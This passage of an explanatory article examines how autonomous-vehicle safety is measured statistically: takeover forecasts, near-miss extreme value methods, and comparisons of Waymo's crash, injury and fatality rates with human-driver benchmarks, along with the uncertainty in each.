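Waymo's reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's takeovers at random points along that month's miles, and repeated the random placement to check whether it affected the results. After each takeover, the models predicted the median distance to the next one. The researchers compared these predictions with what happened and found that most models consistently predicted distances that were too long or too short. They then adjusted each model using its own past errors, which brought the forecasts closer together. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

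A forecast like this helps a company plan its road testing, but Zhao and colleagues say it can't show whether a car is safe enough, however accurate the model has been. Safety depends on how the car behaves after its latest update. An update can make a car worse even if most earlier ones made it better, and the model has no information about the change until the next failure.

They add in their 2020 paper that the test drivers' behavior changes too. As the software improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and pay less attention, so they may miss moments when they should have taken over. A falling takeover rate could therefore mean that the car has become safer, the driver has become less watchful, or both.

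Zhao and colleagues allow that a growth model could supply a starting belief for a Bayesian calculation. Someone would first have to remove harmless takeovers from the log and add dangerous moments that nobody noticed. They would also have to check that predictions made with 99% confidence come true about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence levels.

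### Near misses and extreme values

Near-miss methods measure how close each encounter came to a collision, whether or not anyone intervened. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. The value reaches zero at contact. An autonomous car's sensors can provide this measure for every encounter, so near-miss data build up much faster than crash data.

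Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events at or beyond the edge of the data, provides a way to get from near misses to crashes. Hydrologists use it to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record. For traffic, an analyst chooses a strict threshold, such as one second, and keeps only the encounters that fell below it. Let $z$ be how far below the threshold an encounter fell, so that contact means $z = 1$ second. If the threshold is strict enough, the chance that one of these encounters falls at least $z$ below it is approximately

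$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale $\sigma$ describes how far below the threshold encounters typically fall, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly closer encounters become rare. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-z/\sigma}$. The analyst estimates both numbers from the near misses and then extends the curve to contact.

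An invented example shows how sensitive the estimated collision rate is to $\xi$. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and has 100 encounters with less than one second to collision, and that $\sigma$ is 0.2 seconds. If $\xi$ is zero, the chance that such an encounter ends in contact is $e^{-5}$, or 0.67%, which gives one collision every 1.5 million miles. If $\xi$ is 0.1, the chance is 1.7%, or one collision every 580,000 miles. If $\xi$ is −0.1, the chance is about 0.1%, or one collision every 10 million miles, and if $\xi$ is −0.2, the formula gives a chance of zero.

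The standard error of $\xi$, when estimated from $n$ near misses, is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 near misses it is about 0.1, so estimates of −0.1 and 0.1 are both compatible with a true value of zero, but they imply collision rates that differ by a factor of nearly 18. Halving the error takes four times as many near misses. Relaxing the threshold would provide more of them, but the formula is only reliable for extreme encounters.

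A larger sample doesn't help if crashes and near misses have different causes. The method treats them as the same kind of encounter, differing only in severity. This is reasonable for a car that habitually follows too closely, because it will have many near misses before it hits anything. But a car whose software fails to recognise an overturned lorry may drive into it without any earlier near miss.

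Researchers can also check the forecasts against later collisions. A large fleet can provide enough data to do this for minor collisions within a few million miles, but checking a forecast of deaths takes as many miles as counting deaths. The method also predicts only contact, so estimating deaths still depends on how severe the fleet's collisions are.

### When the log omits the type of failure

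Crash counts, takeover reports and software logs often record that a failure occurred but not what kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much this missing detail can matter. Their example is a monitor, software that checks an autonomous car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when the plan was safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a miss).

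They used conservative Bayesian inference, which combines partial prior knowledge with test results and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both. In their example, an assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets its target of at most 1.09 failures per 10 billion decisions. The assessor also assumes that false alarms and misses each occur at a rate of at least one per thousand trillion decisions.

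Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure, which gives the assessor 95% confidence that its failure rate is below some limit. Then it fails once, and the assessor's confidence drops. To restore 95% confidence in the same limit, the calculation requires about 10 billion more decisions without a failure if the log doesn't record the type of failure, and about 10 trillion more if it does.

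Knowing the type of failure makes the assessor more cautious because it permits a more pessimistic explanation. Suppose the failure was a miss. The assessor can't rule out that, if the monitor meets its target, nearly all of its rare failures are false alarms. In that case, a monitor that meets its target would almost never miss anything, so a miss would be strong evidence that this one doesn't. An assessor who knows only that something failed can't draw this conclusion. If the assessor sets a minimum only for all failures together, and none for each type, no number of further successes can restore the lost confidence.

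Before any failure occurs, the type of failure makes no difference, so both calculations give the same answer. When logs are incomplete, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that could have produced the total and using the worst result.

Their targets and probabilities are illustrative, and they count decisions by one component, which nobody has converted into miles or crashes. They also assume every decision in the log has been judged correctly, which is difficult in practice. If the monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, that doesn't show braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as Schwall and colleagues did for takeovers.

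Crash reports require similar work. Teoh and colleagues read the written account of every incident to establish the type of crash and whether it was worth reporting to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case without that agreement. They say this method will not be sustainable as driverless fleets and the number of incidents grow.

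## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

The human crash rate is an estimate, and researchers must choose which crashes, roads, cars and drivers to include. These choices can reverse the result. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes a 2018 study by Banerjee and colleagues, which compared 42 crashes of autonomous test cars in California with national data and concluded that the cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by two of those same researchers, which found that Google's test cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers. California required companies to report crashes with any amount of damage, but the 2017 study excluded those too minor for a police report.

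### Crashes that nobody reports

Most American data on driverless crashes come from reports required by a federal order in force since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. Companies have five days to report a driverless car's crash if it kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leads to a tow. They report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if their car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

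A company no longer has to report that someone gently bumped its stationary robotaxi. Other vehicles hit robotaxis far more often than robotaxis hit them, so in most of the minor crashes that this change removes from the reports, the robotaxi was struck. The share of reports in which the robotaxi hit something could therefore rise even if the cars drove exactly as before. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep these reporting terms and plans to write them into permanent regulations.

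Human drivers report crashes much less often. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. One reason is that drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's summary of its study.

If police reports cover only 68% of injury crashes, the true human rate is the reported rate divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher. Waymo makes this correction to its injury benchmark. Without it, the benchmark would be 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reported reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is larger for property-damage crashes. If 60% of them go unreported, the true human rate is 2.5 times the reported rate. Waymo's safety page also gives a figure of 69.7% unreported, which would make the true rate 3.3 times the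 reported one.

Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily calculate a margin of error for the national estimate. It doesn't correct for under-reporting of serious-injury or airbag crashes. Some of those probably go unreported too, so these two comparisons are more likely to understate Waymo's advantage than exaggerate it.

### Crashes, vehicles and deaths

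A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 5.93 million crashes, involving 10.53 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

A fleet's record is a vehicle rate, because the company counts every crash that involves one of its cars and divides by the miles those cars drove. It should therefore be compared with the human vehicle rate, 3.3 crashes per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about 78% worse if it were compared with 1.9. The early comparison of Google's cars with human drivers used 1.9, so Google's rate of 8.5 crashes per million miles looked about 4.5 times as high as the human rate. With 3.3, the ratio is about 2.6, before any allowance for minor crashes.

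The same problem affects deaths. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is twice Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The roads differ, but much of the gap arises because a two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements. If a driverless fleet had the same involvement rate as human drivers in those cities, comparing it with the national death rate would make it look twice as deadly as human drivers.

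The choice of unit also changes how far a fleet has to drive. By the rule of three, a fleet with no fatal-crash involvements would need to drive about 136 million miles on those streets to show that its rate was no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's figure, which was based on deaths, was 275 million miles.

Waymo leaves out crashes that its car contributed to without touching anything, because police databases don't list vehicles that were not hit. This treats driverless cars and human drivers alike. But if a robotaxi brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash doesn't count against Waymo.

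### Which streets

Waymo's benchmark follows a method that Scanlon and colleagues at the company published in 2024. They took police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which excluded motorways. Waymo later added a weighting for where in each city its cars drive. If $h_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

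$$h = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average rate is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, the human benchmark weighted to match is 5.0. A fleet that crashes 2.5 times per million miles would then have a crash rate 11% below the city average but 50% below that of human drivers on the same streets.

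The effect is even larger in San Francisco. The table gives injury-crash rates per million miles for human drivers, from Waymo and from Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's rates exclude its correction for unreported crashes so that the two sets are comparable.

| City | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
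| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two human benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars at the time drove mostly within San Francisco itself. In the Insurance Institute's data, Waymo had 0.31 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 76% below Teoh and colleagues' benchmark and 93% below Waymo's.

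Teoh and colleagues consider the wider area a reasonable comparison, since people drive throughout it. But most people want to know how the robotaxis compare with people driving on the same streets, and Waymo's weighting comes closer to measuring that. It still can't correct for differences within an area, such as a fleet using quieter roads.

### Tesla's comparison

Road type matters most when only one side of the comparison includes motorways. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, Goodall (2023) examined Tesla's quarterly reports, which compared the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot with an average for all American vehicles. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under human supervision. Drivers used it mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

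In the cities covered by the Insurance Institute's data, about 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on motorways. If 40% of the driving took place there (an assumption for illustration), the human rate would be about 1.7 crashes per million miles on motorways, 4.1 on other roads and 3.1 overall. A system that people used only on motorways would then appear to cut crashes by 45% compared with the overall human rate, even if it made no difference.

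Human supervision also distorts the result. The supervising human catches some of the software's mistakes, as test drivers do, and may switch the system off when traffic becomes difficult, so that the hardest miles count as manual driving. The crash count also depends on how a company treats crashes just after a takeover. NHTSA's order covers any crash in which the system was on during the previous 30 seconds, and a company that used a shorter window would attribute fewer crashes to its software.

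Tesla also counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while the national average covered crashes reported to the police. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have crashes that deploy an airbag in their own car at a rate of 1.06 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes at 4.06 per million miles. Comparing the two rates would make the drivers measured by airbag deployments seem 74% safer, even though both rates describe human drivers.

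A comparison built this way would make Autopilot look safer whether or not it improved safety, so it can't show whether Autopilot did. The flaws in the comparison don't show that Autopilot was dangerous, either.

### Which hours, cars and drivers

Waymo's researchers found that human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. In the Insurance Institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The difference may only mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

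If driverless cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, ignoring the time of day makes them look less safe by comparison. Suppose human drivers crash twice as often per mile in the dark and do 20% of their driving then, while a robotaxi fleet does 40%. The overall human crash rate is 1.2 times the daytime rate, but it would be 1.4 times if people drove as much at night as the fleet does. A fleet with a crash rate 50% below the overall human rate would be 57% below the adjusted one.

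Robotaxis are also newer than most cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers in general and of people driving the newest cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

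These results imply that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Using the lower injury benchmark reduced Waymo's advantage by only two percentage points because that advantage was so large. A fleet with only 20% fewer injury claims than the general benchmark would have had no advantage left.

Claims data are useful because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. But these were liability claims, which people make against a driver they hold responsible, so they leave out many crashes in which someone else was plainly at fault, such as when a driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi. Many of Waymo's crashes happen this way, so a count of liability claims is likely to favour Waymo more than a count of all crashes would.

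A common objection to these benchmarks is that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo uses a stricter standard when it tests how well its software avoids collisions, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It can't turn this standard into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive. Teoh and colleagues regard comparisons with the average driver and the capable driver as addressing different questions, how people drive and how well they could drive.

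The Insurance Institute found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below the human average, so careful drivers would have to crash 68% less often than average to match it. They may well fall short of that, since careless drivers hit careful ones too, but there are no data on careful drivers' crash rate to confirm it.

Professional drivers are another possible comparison, since robotaxis compete with them directly. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used Uber drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark. Waymo says that no public source has both crashes and mileage for such drivers across the range of outcomes Waymo reports.

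### The Insurance Institute's study

Teoh and colleagues made the most detailed comparison from outside Waymo. They compared the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 with human driving, using police-reported crashes from Arizona, California and Texas and federal estimates of how much people drive in each urban area. They excluded motorways from both the crashes and the miles. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles in the period, and human drivers about 222 billion.

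The researchers considered which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the cars had no expensive sensors or company name on their sides. They judged that 159 crashes, or 22%, would certainly or possibly have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% range 60% to 75%). Their injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81% (95% range 68% to 89%).

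The filter matters a great deal, as the study's own counts show:

| Waymo driverless crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 that companies reported | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Certain and possible police reports | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Certain police reports only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is plainly unfair to Waymo because it counts Waymo's minor scrapes but only the human crashes reported to police. The researchers chose the more cautious of the other two rows. Their judgements are still subjective, and they had to base them on accounts that the companies wrote and sometimes partly redacted.

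The federal reports also record whether the police were involved. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged unreportable, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 68% of the certain ones. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their filter was cautious, because many of the crashes they counted had no recorded police involvement. But the unreportable group was so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. Across all three groups, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 that passed the filter. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, counting only those with police involvement would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 64%.

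In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to the companies' accounts. On a sample chosen to match the Insurance Institute's, the model classified 26.8% of crashes as certainly or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would lower the reduction to about 61%. Most of the advantage remains under both alternatives.

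The results varied widely between cities. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Its Austin crash rate was slightly above the human one, by 3% according to the preprint and by 4% according to IIHS's summary. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. The reduction in San Francisco was small partly because the human rate came from a wide area.

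The overall human rate weights each city by how much people drive there, but Waymo did far more of its driving in Phoenix than in Los Angeles. Weighting the city rates by Waymo's miles instead gives a 67% reduction, and weighting them by both city and year gives 69%, so the choice of weighting made little difference.

Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars, and 81% of the crashes with an empty car damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but one that could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add traffic to the roads.

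Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the study confirmed its own earlier analysis, which found 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The two studies used different methods but are not fully independent, because both relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports Waymo had filed. If Waymo had overstated its mileage, both results would be too favourable.

Jang's study avoids the mileage problem by looking only at the kinds of crash that occur. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang used the recorded points of contact to determine which vehicle struck the other, because the companies' written accounts proved unreliable on this. The contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26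 crashes, but a language model reading the written accounts identified only seven of them.

This supports the Insurance Institute's finding that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but researchers can't tell from the mix of crashes how often driverless cars crash. They also need mileage from every company. The Insurance Institute's study could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars, which had 41 crashes that passed its filter. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and location. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage to its order, which it described as an early-warning system for defects and not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

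## What the driverless record shows so far

Waymo's cars passed one million driverless miles in January 2023 and had driven 271 million by the end of June 2026. The total was 127 million at the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so the cars drove more than half of the distance in the following nine months. The newest results, which Waymo announced on 24 September 2026, cover all 271 million miles.

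### From one million miles to 271 million

Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reported 20 collisions and no injuries. Two were serious enough for a federal database of crashes that are reported to police and leave at least one vehicle needing a tow. The other 18 were minor contacts, including one in which the wind blew a plastic sign stand into a car. In more than half of the 20 collisions, a human driver hit a stationary Waymo.

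The driverless cars drove in both Phoenix and San Francisco, and a million miles without an injury is weak evidence of safety if most of them were in Phoenix. Waymo's current benchmark for Phoenix is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have a 14% chance of driving a million miles without one. For San Francisco the benchmark is 6.71, and the chance would be about 0.1%.

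By December 2023 Waymo had analysed 7.13 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The total reached 22.2 million miles in June 2024, 15.4 million of them in Phoenix.

In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers that covered 56.7 million miles. They sorted the crashes that Waymo had reported to the federal government into 11 types, such as intersection crashes and crashes with pedestrians. They also classified each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo. They compared the rate for each type with Waymo's location-weighted human benchmark.

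To calculate the uncertainty, Waymo uses a method that treats both crash counts as subject to chance. Suppose the fleet drives $n$ miles at a crash rate of $\lambda$, and human drivers cover $N$ miles at a rate of $H$. If all their crashes go into one pile, the chance that any given crash belongs to the fleet is

$$p = \frac{\lambda n}{\lambda n + HN}$$

The observed split gives a 95% range for $p$, and rearranging the formula turns this into a range for $\lambda/H$. Human drivers cover so many miles that chance variation in their crash count hardly affects the range. In an example with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles, Waymo found that the range barely changed once the human benchmark covered more than 100 million miles.

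The study found 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Later in 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed Waymo's data on nearly 100 million miles and argued on medical grounds for wider use of the technology, eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reported. Waymo published further updates in March, June and September 2026.

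| Driverless miles | Period | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | published December 2023 | – | – | 85% |
| 56.7 million | published 2025 | 85% | – | 79% |
| Nearly 100 million | to mid-2025 | 91% | – | 80% |
| 170.7 million | to December 2025 | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220.6 million | to March 2026 | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271.3 million | to June 2026 | 95% | 82% | 82% |

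The reduction in injury crashes has stayed between 79% and 85% while the mileage grew almost fortyfold, the fleet entered new cities and the software changed. The reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes, although it appears to have improved steadily. At a benchmark of about 0.23 serious crashes per million miles, a 92% reduction over 170.7 million miles means about three crashes, and Waymo's figures to June 2026 also give a total of three. The rise from 92% to 95% therefore probably reflects another 100 million miles without a serious crash. If the cars' serious-crash rate had not changed, there would still have been about a 17% chance of no serious crashes over that distance.

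### Working out the intervals

Waymo shows its 95% intervals as error bars on charts, but readers can calculate the underlying crash counts from the figures it reports. For the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.05%. The expected number was therefore 47 ÷ 0.9405, or about 50, and the actual number was 3.

If the benchmark is exact, the only uncertainty comes from the three crashes. The upper end of the 95% range is the average at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. That average is 8.77:

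$$e^{-8.77}\left(1 + 8.77 + \frac{8.77^2}{2} + \frac{8.77^3}{6}\right) \approx 0.025$$

The lower end is 0.62, the average at which three or more serious crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. So the fleet's underlying rate would produce between 0.62 and 8.77 serious crashes over this distance, or 1.2% to 17.5% of the 50 expected from human drivers. That is a reduction of between 82% and 99%.

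The same calculation for the 271.3 million miles to June 2026 gives these results:

| Crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
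| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Waymo has driven enough miles to rule out chance as the explanation for these differences. A wrong benchmark could still explain part of them, but the human rate would fall inside Waymo's interval only if the benchmark were 6.6 times too high for serious crashes and 4.8 times too high for injury crashes. The San Francisco benchmarks from Waymo and the Insurance Institute differ by a factor of 3.6, and San Francisco is only one of the five cities.

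The benchmark affects Waymo's estimate of avoided injuries much more than chance does. In its September post, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes than the benchmark predicted, and Waymo assumed that each would have injured at least one person. Chance alone puts the number of avoided crashes between about 810 and 870, but without the correction for crashes that human drivers don't report, the estimate would fall to about 510.

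Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation institute considered the consistency between cities a strength of the results, in a comment that Waymo published in June. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is fairly consistent, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmarks vary much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, the reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, although Waymo's injury rates in the two cities are not far apart. Either the software handles San Francisco's harder streets almost as well as easier ones, or the benchmark there is too high.

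The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo classifies them from police reports, which it has to request. It lists a crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. A crash in Los Angeles in July 2026 may become the fourth. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), Waymo said that a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the opposite lane and ran into the Waymo.

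### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. But federal crash reports and news coverage provide a count of deaths.

NBC Bay Area described a crash in San Francisco on 19 January 2025 as the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. A speeding car ran into a line of vehicles at a traffic light and hit six of them, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died. The federal report to NHTSA gives the Waymo's speed as 0 miles per hour.

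In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo and fell into the road. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and left the scene, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. The motorcyclist's death was the only one the Arizona Daily Star found in the federal data on Waymo's crashes between June 2025 and May 2026.

The third crash was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. Police said a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo by late August and reported that nobody had held the robotaxi responsible for any of them.

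The 271 million miles include two fatal crashes, each with one death. They exclude the Dallas crash, which happened after June and outside the five cities in Waymo's comparison. At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.95 deaths over the same distance. The chance of two or fewer deaths at that rate is 43%, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

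However, a fleet's record counts involvements in fatal crashes rather than deaths. In the Insurance Institute's four cities, the human rate is 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 6.0 involvements over Waymo's distance.

| Human benchmark | Average over 271 million miles | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 or fewer | Chance of 2 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
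| Deaths, whole US | 2.95 | 5% | 21% | 43% |
| Involvement in fatal crashes, four cities | 6.0 | 0.3% | 2% | 6% |

The second comparison is fairer and more favourable to Waymo, but it still falls just short of 95% confidence. Two fatal crashes instead of six is a 67% reduction, with a 95% interval from 96% fewer to 21% more. The fleet would have passed a test at 95% confidence if the benchmark had been only about 5% higher. The benchmark is less precise than that, because it leaves out Atlanta and does not account for which streets Waymo's cars used.

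The result also depends on when the count stops. At this benchmark, a test that permits two fatal crashes requires 286 million miles. At its current pace of about 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have reached that distance and passed the test in late July 2026. The Dallas crash followed about two weeks later, and a test that permits three fatal crashes requires 352 million miles, which the fleet would not have reached by mid-August. Someone who chose the stopping date after seeing the results could therefore have stopped in July and announced success.

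One could also count only deaths that a Waymo caused. That number appears to be zero, whereas the national death rate would predict 2.95 deaths and give a 5% chance of none. But the human benchmark must then also exclude deaths that the driver did not cause, such as those of pedestrians who stepped in front of a car that couldn't stop. This lowers the expected number below 2.95 and makes zero deaths weaker evidence of safety.

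Fault can also be disputed. Westword describes a minor crash in Denver in August 2026 where a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into an empty Waymo. Both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, while the company said the car was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver who had been following too closely. Counting every crash regardless of fault avoids the need to settle such disputes.

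Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so the two fatal crashes are presumably among its three serious crashes. The same benchmarks suggest that about one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal. At that rate, the chance that two or more of Waymo's three would be fatal is about 3%. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that the 95% reduction in serious crashes also holds for deaths.

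Instead of a death rate, Waymo cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In all the real fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, somebody else's driving put the Waymo in danger, as in the second set of simulations. The results suggest that Waymo's cars would rarely start the kinds of crash that kill people, but the simulations can't include mistakes that human drivers don't make.

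### What one death can show

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The website Humanoid Liability notes that a safety driver was in the car, so the crash was not part of any driverless record. A single crash is also weak evidence of how often such crashes happen.

When a fleet has had one death, the 95% confidence interval for its expected number of deaths is 0.025 to 5.57. The true death rate could therefore be from about one-fortieth to more than five times the observed rate of one death divided by the miles driven.

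Suppose Uber's cars had driven 3 million miles by then. The simple estimate would be 33 deaths per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human rate. But the range would run from 0.8 to 186, which just includes the human rate of 1.09. At 2 million miles, the range would start at 1.3 and exclude the human rate.

Even those ranges are too simple, because people look up a company's mileage after a death draws attention to it. Several companies were testing cars at the time, so a death involving at least one company's cars was more likely than a death involving any particular company's.

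Waymo has driven much farther, but its estimated fatal crash rate is still sensitive to single events. A third fatal crash within the 271 million miles would have raised the rate by half, from 0.74 to 1.11 per 100 million miles. One more injury crash would have raised the injury rate by only about half a percent.

### Other operators

No comparable record exists for any other company. Amazon's Zoox runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, and Tesla runs them in Austin. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't have to publish theirs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

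Without Cruise's mileage, the 41 crashes that passed the Insurance Institute's filter aren't enough to establish whether its fleet crashed less often than human drivers. Its crash rate would have matched the human average of 4.06 per million miles if it had driven 10 million miles. At 32 million miles, it would have matched Waymo's rate of 1.28, which is less than a third of the human average.

A crash total can also make a large fleet look dangerous. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reported that federal records listed 797 Waymo crashes in six months. If those were the first six months of 2026, when Waymo drove about 101 million miles in its five main cities, the rate was roughly 8 crashes per million miles. That is close to the 7.4 per million in the Insurance Institute's data before the researchers removed minor contacts.

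Companies would not be comparable on mileage alone, because they drive on different streets. Specialists at Johns Hopkins University and other academic institutions also point to the lack of uniform standards, according to Infobae. Waymo's results therefore can't support a claim that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers.

### Critics and Waymo's replies

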